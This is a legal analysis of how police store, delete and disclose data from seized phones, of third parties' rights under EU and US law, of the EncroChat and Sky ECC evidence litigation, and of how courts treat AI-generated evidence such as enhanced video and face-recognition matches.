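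People in the United States can ask a federal court to order the return of unlawfully seized property, including data. The baseball players' union won the return of the drug-test results this way, but most third parties never learn of a seizure.

### Two EU rulings on storage periods

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on how long police may keep fingerprints, photographs and DNA. The earlier case, C-118/22, concerned a Bulgarian man convicted of giving false testimony. He had served a year's probation and been legally rehabilitated, but the police refused to remove him from their register, and Bulgarian law let them keep his data until he died.

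In January 2024, the Court held that a country may not keep such data on everyone convicted of an intentional offence until they die, without regularly reviewing whether the police still need it. People must also be able to have the data erased once the police no longer need it. Keeping the data for life may still be justified for some offenders.

The later ruling, C-57/23, was more favourable to the police. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, reports that in November 2025 the Court accepted a Czech system with no maximum storage period. Police must regularly review whether storage is still strictly necessary, and delete the data if it is not. Internal police rules may govern the review, as long as national law, including court decisions, sufficiently limits police discretion.

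The rulings are compatible, because both make periodic review the decisive safeguard, and Bulgaria had no such review. But a government that reads only the 2024 ruling might set firm limits, while one that relies on the 2025 ruling can leave nearly everything to the police. Wahl notes that the Court also went against its Advocate General, who had wanted strict procedural safeguards for the reviews.

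Police forces could afford to review the phones they copy. If a force copies 5,000 phones a year and keeps each copy for ten years, it holds 50,000 copies. Reviewing each one every three years, at half an hour per review, would take about 8,300 hours a year, or roughly five full-time staff. In half an hour, a reviewer could decide whether police still need the copy for the case, but not whether they need data about each of the 745 uninvolved people on the hypothetical phone. A sensible default would be to delete everything outside the case file unless somebody gives a reason to keep it.

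Neither ruling concerned people like these. Their claim to deletion ought to be stronger than a convicted man's, since police cannot identify any offence they committed. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), which ruled against storing fingerprints and DNA indefinitely from people who had not been convicted.

### Europol and the data it had to delete

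Europol, the EU's police agency, receives large datasets from national forces, including copies of seized devices. Its rules allowed it to keep data only on certain kinds of people, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and suspects' contacts, so it had to work out who was in each dataset. But by 2019 it held large amounts of unsorted data.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU bodies, began an inquiry that year and reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. National police had sent the data over the previous six years, according to The Verge's *Europol ordered to delete petabytes of data not clearly linked to crime*. ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices* reports that the data concerned at least 250,000 people. ITPro gives the volume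 as four terabytes, which is probably a mistake, since the Guardian reported at least four petabytes, a thousand times as much.

The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and required it to delete whatever it had not sorted by then. Europol had 12 months to comply for data it already held. It objected that the police investigations it supports often last longer than six months. This objection is fair for a gang's seized server, where millions of messages may identify people only by nickname, but it is weaker for data that Europol had held for years.

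The European Parliament and the Council changed the law before the 12 months were over. Under the 2022 regulation, Europol may take up to 18 months to sort new data, or up to three years in justified cases. It may also use unsorted data to support a specific investigation. Two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, allowed it to keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions. The Supervisor criticised the reform on 27 June 2022, the day it was published, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor remains highly critical of Europol’s new rules*.

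The Supervisor then asked the EU courts to annul the two articles, arguing that lawmakers must not "move the goalposts" after a regulator has acted. A lower court dismissed the case in 2023 without examining that argument, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeal on 17 November 2026. According to *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026), the judges reasoned that the Supervisor is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate. Unlike the main EU institutions, it has to show that a law directly affects its own legal position. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* ("EU ruling makes the EU's data-protection authority meaningless"; Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the Court found the Supervisor had not shown this, since it had formally lost no powers.

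The title exaggerates, because the Supervisor can still inspect Europol and order it to delete data that the current rules do not allow. But lawmakers can now cancel the effect of such an order, and the Supervisor cannot challenge them. The Court did not decide whether Articles 74a and 74b are lawful. Someone whose data Europol kept might still get a court to decide that, but only after finding out that Europol had the data.

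The European Commission wants to go further. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in June 2026, argues that large-scale data processing has become a core part of police cooperation rather than an exception. It also says that police miss links between cases because information remains scattered across countries. As evidence, it cites the Commission's own assessment of the 2022 powers, *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parliament und den Rat* (2025).

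Under the proposal, Europol could collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide later whether the data was relevant, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that the Supervisor supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits, because the agency could keep such data for a long, unspecified period. The proposal does keep one useful duty, in an annex. If Europol learns that it has put someone in the wrong category, it must delete any data that the right category does not allow.

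Campaigners also object to weaker supervision. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* says that Europol could begin sensitive processing without the Supervisor's approval if it considered the work urgent and necessary, or if the Supervisor took longer than two months to reply. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech backed expansion of Europol policing agency* says that both conditions must apply, which would make the exception much narrower. Parliament and the Council can still amend the text. Adding a fixed sorting period would answer most of the criticism about storage.

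A deletion order also works only if the regulator knows where the data is. In May 2026, former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had run "shadow systems" for years outside its main network and the data-protection rules that apply there. Statewatch reports that Front-LEX, a legal campaign group, has asked the Supervisor to ban the systems and that its complaint was still pending in September.

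### Who has to be told?

Articles 13 to 17 of the LED give people rights to learn about their data and have it corrected or deleted, but each right has wide exceptions.

| Article | What a person can expect | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General information, with more detail in "specific cases" | States may delay, limit or omit the detail |
| 14 | An answer on whether police hold their data, and access to it | Article 15 lets police refuse to protect investigations, security or other people |
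| 15 | A written refusal with reasons | Police may leave out reasons that would give away what they are protecting |
| 16 | Correction or deletion | Police may restrict the use of data they need as evidence |
| 17 | A check by the regulator on the person's behalf | The regulator may reveal only that it has checked |

In *Landeck*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities must tell people why a judge authorised access to their data. It based this duty on people's right to go to court. National law may delay giving this information but may not set a general rule against giving it.

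The judgment requires police to inform "the data subjects", which in the directive means anyone the data relates to. Read literally, that covers the invented phone's owner and the 750 other people on it. But the Court was considering a man whose own phone police had seized, and it left the details to national procedure. A national court could therefore limit the duty to the phone's owner, but it would be harder to justify never telling a contact whose messages police read, copied into the file and used.

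National laws differ on when Article 13 requires individual notice. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found that Hamburg requires police to give people further information when they have collected their data secretly, and that Slovenia has a similar rule. Bulgaria and France largely repeat the directive without explaining which cases count as "specific". Seizing a phone is secret from everyone whose data is on it except the owner, though police could argue that it is not secret because the owner knows.

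German criminal procedure has more detailed rules for covert measures. Under section 101 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, authorities must notify the people who took part in tapped phone calls, not just the suspect. They may delay notice while it would endanger the investigation or someone's life, but a court must approve any delay beyond 12 months. Once notified, people have two weeks to ask a court to review the measure.

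Two exceptions apply to people who were not the target. Authorities need not notify someone who was only slightly affected by a phone tap and probably has no interest in knowing, such as a pizza shop that took the suspect's order. They also need not try to identify an unknown caller if the effort, or the further intrusion on the caller or others, would be disproportionate.

These rules do not cover an ordinary phone seizure, because German law treats it as an open measure. A friend who spoke to the suspect for ten minutes on a tapped line may therefore be notified, but not one whose messages from the past five years police copied from the phone. US federal law has a similar gap. After a wiretap, the people named in the order must receive notice, and a judge may also require notice to others whose conversations police intercepted, but no general rule requires notice to the contacts on a searched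 phone.

### The case against notifying everyone

Police would object that notifying all 750 people whose data is on the phone is impossible. Many appear only as a nickname, a number or a face in the background. To notify them, officers would first have to identify them, perhaps by running 200 strangers' faces through a database, which would intrude on them more than the original search did. Bas Seyyar and Geradts raised a similar objection in their assessment of Hansken.

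Notifying contacts could also harm the phone's owner. If police wrote to 400 contacts, the owner's employer, landlord and most of their family would learn that police had investigated the owner for handling stolen goods, even if a court later acquitted the owner. The letter would also warn any accomplice among the contacts.

These arguments rule out a duty to notify everyone, but police could still have to notify some people. Police already know who a contact is if they have named the contact in a report, searched for them in other databases or questioned their neighbours. They should normally tell people affected this much about the search once the case allows. The letter need not reveal what the phone's owner was suspected of. For the invented phone, police might have to send a dozen letters.

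When a search affects a larger group, people can sign up in advance to be notified afterwards. In 2018 Berlin introduced a system that let residents register a mobile number and receive a text message if it had appeared in a tower dump, once notice could no longer harm the investigation. The authorities did not have to identify the owners of the other phones. A similar system could work for contacts' phone numbers on seized devices, although the register would need careful protection because it would list people worried about police searches.

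### Asking the police

People who have not been notified can ask the police whether the force holds their data. For a third party, the answer may depend on how the police search. A force that looks only in its index of suspects will find no record of a suspect's friend, even if her messages are in an evidence store. If it searches every copied phone for her name, it has to open material about thousands of other people. The force could find most of her data with less intrusion by searching a restricted index of phone numbers and email addresses that returns only a yes or no to the officer.

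Police should suspend routine deletion of a person's data once that person has asked for access, as a case involving Europol shows. In 2018 Dutch police sent Europol data on a political activist whom they had labelled a potential terrorist. Europol refused his request to see it, and he complained to the Supervisor. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues describe how the Dutch police then suggested deleting the data as a "solution to the problem", so that Europol would not have to show it to him. Europol deleted the data but could still recover it. The Supervisor warned that permanent deletion would have been a serious infringement.

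*The Future of Digitalisation in EU Law Enforcement* summarises research by Teresa Quintel, who finds that replacing Europol's separate databases with a "data lake", a large shared platform, makes it increasingly difficult for people to know how the agency uses their data or to exercise their rights.

If police refuse someone access to their personal data, that person can turn to the regulator but may learn very little. When French police object to disclosure, the regulator, CNIL, tells the person only that it has made the necessary checks, even if it thinks the police could safely release the data. The person doesn't know whether CNIL found an error or had anything deleted. In a 2023 Belgian case, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to challenge the outcome of such a check in court.

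### What regulators have found

In October 2024 CNIL found serious violations in France's criminal-records database, known as TAJ, which also holds data on victims. Many people did not know they were in it, and a large backlog of requests kept others from seeing their records or having them corrected or deleted. CNIL gave the authorities until 31 October 2026 to comply. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues criticise the two-year period because the order concerned basic duties. Clearing the backlog takes time, but people with wrong records were still affected by them in the meantime.

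Belgium's police regulator has repeatedly criticised poor data and missed deletion dates in the national police database. By one estimate, the database covers nearly one in four Belgians and keeps some data for 30 years. In 2023 the regulator described unlawful searches by officers as a structural problem. Czech police had used facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025 after an inspection.

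These findings come from a campaign network's report on five selected countries, with illustrative cases from others, so they cannot show how common violations are. The Commission's first review, in 2022, is not a much better measure. It left out the national police laws that govern what officers may do, partly because too little data was available. Of the five countries, only France publishes figures on access requests, and those cover only requests made through CNIL, which have risen significantly since 2018.

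A system that relies on complaints will miss most unlawful storage of third parties' data. Article 55 of the LED lets a non-profit group complain on behalf of someone who has authorised it, but people who don't know that police have their messages cannot authorise anyone. Regulators therefore need to inspect police forces on their own initiative, but the European Data Protection Board has found that most lack the staff to do much of this. Even a small office could check 50 randomly chosen closed cases each year to see whether the phone copies, backups and embeddings have been deleted.

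## What courts do with unlawfully obtained or AI-made evidence

If the stolen-goods case goes to trial, the phone's owner may argue that police broke data-protection law and ask the court to exclude what they found. Such requests usually fail in Europe. EU law largely lets member states decide what evidence is admissible, and most of their courts exclude evidence only in exceptional cases.

### Five answers to the same breach

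Suppose a judge allowed officers to read three months of messages on the hypothetical phone. The officers read all five years and found a message from outside the permitted period in which the owner admits knowing that some watches were stolen. The message is genuine, and the officers clearly exceeded what the judge allowed. Courts in five countries would probably treat the message as follows.

| Country | What the court asks | Likely result |
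|---|---|---|
| Germany | Does the breach outweigh the public interest in prosecuting? | Admitted, unless officers ignored the limit deliberately or arbitrarily |
| Netherlands | How important was the rule, how serious was the breach, and what harm did it do? | The court records the breach or reduces the sentence; exclusion is rarer |
| France | Did the breach harm the interests of the person complaining? | If so, the court can annul the search and whatever depended on it |
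| England and Wales | Would the evidence make the trial too unfair? | Admitted, because the owner can respond to a genuine message |
| United States | Did officers violate the defendant's own Fourth Amendment rights? | Excluded, unless an exception applies |

In English law, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) lets a judge refuse prosecution evidence. Judges consider how police obtained the evidence only as part of deciding whether the trial would be fair. In the United States, the main exception to the rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence covers evidence that officers obtained in good faith, for example under a warrant that a court later finds invalid. It would not normally help officers who ignored the limits of a valid warrant.

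The European Court of Human Rights does not require courts to exclude evidence for every privacy violation either. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), British police had bugged a house without a proper legal basis. The court found a violation of privacy but held that the trial had been fair. It confirmed this approach in *Bykov v. Russia* (2009). Two defence groups, the European Criminal Bar Association and Fair Trials, criticise the approach in *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia* (2026), their submission in a pending case. They argue that courts should exclude unlawfully obtained evidence when the prosecution could never have happened without it.

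A strict exclusion rule would give police a reason to follow the judge's order, since they could lose the case if they breached it. But it would also keep a true message from the court, which would harm whoever owned the watches. Under the Dutch approach, the court can still use the message, but a slightly shorter sentence may not bother the officers who broke the rule. Exclusion seems most justified when police deliberately exceed an order or skip prior review, because without it the judge's decision has little effect.

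### NTH Haustechnik: a breach does not decide admissibility

On 18 June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *NTH Haustechnik* that the GDPR does not itself require courts to exclude unlawfully obtained data. A German heating firm had used a former employee's password to get into her private eBay account. The firm accused her of selling about €46,500 worth of its goods.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, national law determines whether a court may use evidence obtained in breach of data protection law. A court that receives such evidence is itself processing personal data, but it has a legal basis because it must rule on the evidence the parties offer. *Obtained in Breach of Data Protection Law*, a law firm's analysis from eh.at, notes that whoever collected the data unlawfully may still have to pay damages or face action from a regulator.

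The Court also held that before a court discloses personal data to the parties or anyone else, it must check that the data is limited to what is necessary and reduce the harm as far as possible. It could, for instance, remove the names of the employee's eBay customers. However, EU law does not generally require courts to let the parties rely on a breach that harms only someone outside the case, so there may be no one in the case who is entitled to enforce this duty for the customers.

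*NTH Haustechnik* was a civil case between private parties under the GDPR, while criminal trials normally fall under the LED. The point about national law still applies to criminal trials, because the Court had already said the same about criminal evidence in 2024. The Court's balancing of interests applies less well, because it relied on the right to a fair trial to let a party present its evidence. In a criminal trial, that right mainly protects the defendant, and the state is the party that broke the rules.

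The duty to minimise disclosure should apply in criminal cases too, since the LED forbids excessive processing. A judge could rely on that duty to remove the friend's clinic messages from a report on the hypothetical phone before it goes to two co-defendants. But the judge would have to leave in anything that might help their defence.

### How police captured EncroChat's users

The main European test of mass-collected evidence concerns EncroChat, which sold modified phones with encrypted messaging. Its server was in Roubaix, northern France. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), the French text of its judgment, describes the operation that collected the evidence.

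French police copied data from the server in 2018 and 2019 with a judge's permission. A joint team that included Dutch experts then used the data to develop a Trojan, a program that secretly gives outsiders access to a device. In spring 2020, with approval from a court in Lille, police put the Trojan on the server and sent it to the phones as a fake update. It reached 32,477 of 66,134 registered users, across 122 countries. About 4,600 were in Germany.

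Police had no specific evidence against most of these people. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office opened a case against unknown users on the theory that using EncroChat was grounds to suspect serious crime. From 3 April to 28 June it consulted data from phones in Germany, with new data arriving daily on a Europol server. Prosecutors in Frankfurt did not ask France for permission to use the data in criminal proceedings until 2 June. They used a European Investigation Order, the standard way for one member state to obtain evidence from another.

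Lannier's *EncroChat* (2026), a history of the litigation, cites figures from the EU agency Eurojust on the operation's results: 6,558 arrests and seizures of more than 100 tonnes of cocaine and 923 weapons. Britain's National Crime Agency said the messages had helped it avert more than 200 threats to life.

The number of arrests equals about a fifth of the number of phones reached, so police read the private messages of many people whom no court has convicted. These figures do not show how many users were innocent, because police could not identify everyone and some of those arrested may not have had an EncroChat phone.

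### The 2024 ruling and the right to comment

One of the German users, known as M.N., went on trial in Berlin for drug offences. The Berlin court doubted that German prosecutors could lawfully use the data and referred the question to the Court of Justice. In its judgment of 30 April 2024 (case C-670/22), the Court largely accepted how the data had been transferred.

Its reasoning depended on a distinction between collecting evidence and passing on evidence that another country already has. A prosecutor may request existing evidence without a judge's approval if national law would allow the same transfer between two domestic cases. The prosecutor does not need specific suspicion against each user unless national law requires it for a domestic transfer. The country requesting the data may not review whether France collected it lawfully, because member states must trust each other to respect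 fundamental rights.

The Court added two protections. Hacking the phones was an interception, so France had to notify the countries where the users were, and this duty also protects the users. A criminal court must also disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. EU law therefore requires exclusion in that situation, but the Court left other questions of admissibility to national law.

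It is unclear what defendants need in order to comment effectively on the evidence. France had classified the details of its Trojan as a defence secret, and eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* notes that the Court did not specify which data the defence must be able to check. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) criticise the ruling because it leaves the proportionality of the transfer to the requesting country's law, so EU law offers very little help.

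The exclusion rule also protects only the fairness of the trial. If France had given every defendant the raw data and a full explanation of the Trojan, courts could have used the messages even though police had collected them from thousands of people without individual suspicion.

### What national courts did

Most national courts have admitted EncroChat messages, for different reasons. England generally bars intercepted messages as evidence, but in February 2021 its Court of Appeal held that the Trojan had copied the EncroChat messages from the phones' storage, not during transmission. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) allowed the evidence in March 2022. In June 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court told judges to assume that France had followed its own law.

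In December 2024, after a trial lasting months, the Berlin court still ruled the evidence inadmissible, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. The court found that police had taken the data from handsets in Germany, not from the server in France. The location mattered because German law would not have allowed police to hack phones in Germany on such a general suspicion.

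In France, defendants tried to have the EncroChat operation annulled. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted the secrecy around the operation in April 2022, citing other safeguards, including a certificate from the technical service that the decrypted results are genuine. A year later, the Court of Cassation held that the rules on decryption did not apply because police had captured the messages in readable form. In January 2025, the same court found the operation sufficiently targeted because it covered only EncroChat users, even though it covered all of them.

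Lannier considers this reading of EU case law too narrow, and the criticism is convincing. Under that reading, police could hack every user of any messaging service and call the operation targeted because it left out everyone else. EncroChat's users were more likely to be criminals than the general public, but whether the operation was proportionate should still depend partly on how many users it affected.

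In March 2025 the Court of Cassation improved one rule by confirming that defendants can challenge the capture without admitting that the phone was theirs. Otherwise they would have had to incriminate themselves to get a hearing.

### A remedy that foreign defendants could not use

Courts outside France often refused to examine what the French police had done, and the French courts might not hear defendants who were on trial elsewhere.

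In September 2024, in *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected applications against France from two people prosecuted in the United Kingdom. It did not decide whether the hacking had violated their rights, because it held that they should first have asked a French court to annul the measures. Lannier doubts that foreign defendants could have known about this option, or that the French courts would have accepted their claims.

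The same question then arose over Sky ECC, a larger encrypted phone network that French police began intercepting in June 2019. The Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether France may deny a remedy to people prosecuted abroad. According to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), a Dutch report from 5 December, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court that foreign defendants should in principle have the same opportunity to challenge the interception in France as defendants in similar French cases. The Court has not yet decided.

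An Italian court had already gone further in October, when judges in Catanzaro excluded all the Sky ECC chats that France had sent. They did so because the defendants could not challenge, in either France or Italy, how police had obtained the chats, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an article by defence lawyers. Biondi agrees that the lack of a remedy is a problem but does not think it should automatically lead to exclusion.

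His solution would preserve evidence of serious crimes if the interception proves lawful, but it may come too late for people who have already served their sentences. Crimesite also points out that nobody knows whether French courts would give defence lawyers the technical details, or what would happen to foreign convictions if those courts found the interception unlawful. If France will not provide a hearing within a reasonable time, the only remedy a trial court can still give is to exclude the evidence.

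Other courts have focused on whether the defence can check the data. In January 2026 a Spanish provincial court held that a fair trial required access to the raw Sky ECC data, and a judge in Imperia, Italy, excluded EncroChat messages because only a filtered selection had reached the trial. ECBA and Fair Trials, which report both rulings, say that in many other cases courts ask the defence for signs that the data is wrong before ordering more disclosure, but the defence needs the data to find those signs.

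Austria's Constitutional Court has set a broader test. APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), a press release by a lawyer with two cases before the court, reports that courts may use foreign chat records only if doing so is compatible with Austrian fundamental rights. A disproportionate intrusion abroad can therefore lead Austrian courts to exclude the records. Austria's Supreme Court must now apply this test to records from EncroChat, Sky ECC and Anom.

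Anom was a phone network that the FBI secretly ran. Its phones sent a copy of every message to investigators. Lithuania collected the copies and passed them to the United States, which shared them with other countries. In January 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) allowed courts to use Anom messages, although the Lithuanian court orders had not been disclosed.

ECBA and Fair Trials contrast Anom's 11,800 users with about 800 arrests. The arrest count dates from around June 2021, when the FBI revealed the operation, so it leaves out later arrests. The gap still shows the weakness of treating everyone who buys a secure phone as a suspect. A court in Zurich similarly observed that journalists, activists and company employees might have used Sky ECC.

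Lawmakers may get a chance to fill some of these gaps. In January 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence on shortcomings in the European Investigation Order, according to Fair Trials (2026). A revised law could guarantee a hearing in the country that collected the data and require that country to keep the raw data until the hearing ends.

### Who can object for people who are not on trial?

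Excluding evidence does not directly help a journalist whose Sky ECC phone was hacked by police but who was not charged, because there is no trial. It also does not directly help the 745 uninvolved people whose data was on the phone in the stolen-goods case. Only a defendant trying to exclude the evidence would represent them at the trial, and defendants often may not rely on other people's rights.

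US law is especially strict about whose rights must have been violated before a court will exclude evidence. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), tax investigators had arranged for a private detective to take a banker's briefcase while the banker was at dinner. They photographed its contents and used what they learned to convict one of the bank's customers. The Supreme Court accepted that the search was illegal but allowed the evidence because the search had not violated the customer's own rights. Under this rule, evidence that police obtain by knowingly breaking the law against one person can be used to convict another.

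French law has a similar limit. A defendant can generally challenge unlawful access to phone-company records only if they are the owner or user of the line, or can show that the search intruded on their own private life.

California once allowed any defendant to object to an illegal search, including a search of somebody else. Its Supreme Court adopted that rule in 1955, mainly to deter police from breaking the law, and voters effectively ended it in 1982. The rule gave defendants a reason to defend other people's privacy, but it also meant that a burglar could go free because police had violated a stranger's rights. A narrower version would let courts exclude evidence when police deliberately violated a third party's rights to get it. That would have covered *Payner* but not cases where police made an honest mistake.

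Even then, nobody would object when police read a friend's messages and found nothing useful. People in that position need remedies outside the trial.

### Damages, constitutional complaints and deletion

Article 56 of the LED entitles people to compensation for damage from unlawful processing. Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman under investigation over the murder of a journalist, won a similar claim against Europol. Europol had extracted data from his phones, and intimate messages between him and his girlfriend then appeared in the press. In March 2024 the Court of Justice awarded him €2,000 and held that he did not have to prove whether Europol or the Slovak authorities had leaked the messages.

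That rule on proof would help third parties, who can rarely find out which agency made a mistake. An award of €2,000 is small for one person, but the 745 uninvolved people on the phone in the invented example would receive €1.49 million in total. Hardly any of them would sue, because few would learn of the breach and most police reading causes less visible harm than a leak to the newspapers. Kočner's girlfriend was as exposed as he was, but the court compensated only him.

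In the United States, people can sue state and local officers for violating the Constitution, but the officers are immune unless they broke a clearly established rule. Claims for damages against federal agents are now even harder to win. These suits work better for someone who spent months in jail after a wrong face match than for someone whose messages police copied but never read.

Constitutional complaints can achieve more because they attack the law itself. In Germany, people can challenge a law on secret surveillance by showing that it is likely to affect them, without proving that police have used it on them. Campaigners obtained the 2023 judgment on cross-case analysis in Hesse and Hamburg this way. US courts require much more proof. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the claimants could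 not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

However, a constitutional complaint usually changes future searches, takes years and deletes nothing. Someone who wants their messages removed has to use the right to erasure or turn to a regulator, with the limits already described. In *Darashev*, decided in June 2026, the Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian police officer who had been a suspect in a robbery investigation but was never charged. His employer kept a record of the suspicion in his personnel file, and he said it had cost him a promotion. The Court held that a clear and proportionate law could justify keeping the data, but that his right to erasure could revive once the employer no longer needed it.

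*Darashev* also shows why deletion may matter more than damages. A payment would not have stopped the next manager from reading the file.

Austria's legal protection commissioner reviews certain covert measures and can appeal on behalf of the people affected. Such an official could partly make up for third parties' lack of knowledge. If countries gave the official access to phone-search orders, AI search logs and the files of closed cases, the official could object for third parties without first having to write to all of them.

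### When the evidence is the software's own conclusion

If an AI search finds a message about stolen watches, the court can read the message itself as evidence. But if software produces a face match, a sharpened picture or a link between two accounts, the court has to decide whether that result is reliable.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a judge near Seattle refused to let a jury see an AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka, charged with murder over a shooting outside a bar, claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show a bystander's phone video that an editor had sharpened with commercial software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and a forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the process had added and changed detail.

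The judge applied Washington's test for new scientific evidence, which asks whether experts in the field generally accept the method. There was no sign that forensic video analysts accepted this one. The judge also feared that the trial would become a dispute about software nobody could properly examine. The defence lost only what the software had added, because the jury could still see the original video.

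The defence offered the enhanced video in *Puloka*, but the court's reasoning applies equally to prosecutors, and it matters even more when an invented detail could identify someone. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and an enhancement method with published error rates might pass the test.

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

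The courts' rules committees published the draft rule in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It was not in force in early December 2026 and, under the normal timetable, which includes review by the Supreme Court and Congress, could not take effect before December 2027. The Justice Department opposed the proposal. One fair objection is that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence under existing rules, but a separate rule would still make it harder to present a program's answer as a plain fact.

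Rule 707 would do little about AI that police use only to find suspects. If police use a face search to identify X as the stranger with the box, and a witness then picks X from a line-up, prosecutors could call the witness without mentioning the software. The judge would then have no machine-generated evidence to test. The rule would also apply only in federal courts, while state courts hear most US criminal cases.

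### What the defence needs to know about a search

To challenge an identification that relied on face recognition software, the defence has to know that police used the software and how they used it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face search that had led police to a robbery suspect, including the program's error rates, the original and edited pictures, and the other candidates it had returned. If one of those candidates looked more like the robber, that could have been important to the defence.

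The same reasoning supports disclosure when AI searches messages. In the earlier example, a tool missed three of the 30 relevant messages on a phone, and one of the three could have cleared the phone's owner. The defence can look for missed messages if it knows the software version, the questions officers asked, the threshold, the dates and apps they searched, and which results they rejected. A log of this information is short and reveals little about third parties.

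If police object that the log would reveal secrets, a court can limit who sees it, but should not accept a conclusion that nobody outside the police can test. In the EU, the Court of Justice's rule on a defendant's ability to comment effectively on evidence is a good basis for this. Although C-670/22 concerned evidence from another country, the Court derived the rule from the general right to a fair trial, which can be violated as easily by keeping an algorithm secret as by keeping a Trojan secret.

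The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), which arose from the prosecution of former bankers. Prosecutors had used software to search a very large collection of files, and the defence could not search it in the same way. The court said the defence should in principle have had a chance to help set the search criteria. It found no violation on this point, partly because the bankers had not asked an Icelandic court for access.

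### Should the defence get the full copy?

Knowing the settings may not be enough, because the defence may want to run its own search. In 2017 Liam Allan's rape trial in London collapsed after prosecutors belatedly disclosed messages from the complainant's phone that undermined their case. Police had held the messages for months. The trial's collapse is a strong argument against letting investigators alone decide what is relevant.

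But a full copy also gives the defence everyone else's data. This is a minor problem if the defendant owns the phone, because the defendant could already read most of it, but much more serious if the phone belongs to a victim or another defendant. In the stolen-goods case, an accomplice given a full copy of the owner's phone would get 20,000 photographs and the friend's messages to a clinic. In a rape case, the accused could get years of the complainant's conversations with relatives.

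EU Directive 2012/13 entitles suspects to see the material evidence for and against them, but allows authorities to withhold some of it if disclosure could seriously threaten another person's fundamental rights. A court must be able to review the refusal, and the trial must remain fair. The duty to minimise disclosure from *NTH Haustechnik* is consistent with this approach.

Courts can often give the defence restricted access to the data. The defence could give search terms to a technician from outside the investigation, without showing them to the prosecutor, and receive only the matches. If that is not enough, a defence expert could examine the whole copy in a secure room, with a ban on taking away anything irrelevant. US law already uses a similar arrangement for child abuse images, which stay under government or court control while the defence examines them.

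Working in a secure room takes defendants time and money, and those who rely on legal aid may not be able to pay an expert. The state should give the defence the same AI search tools the police used, and log the defence's searches where prosecutors cannot see them. If a search finds evidence that helps the defendant, the judge can remove the names of uninvolved people and release it.
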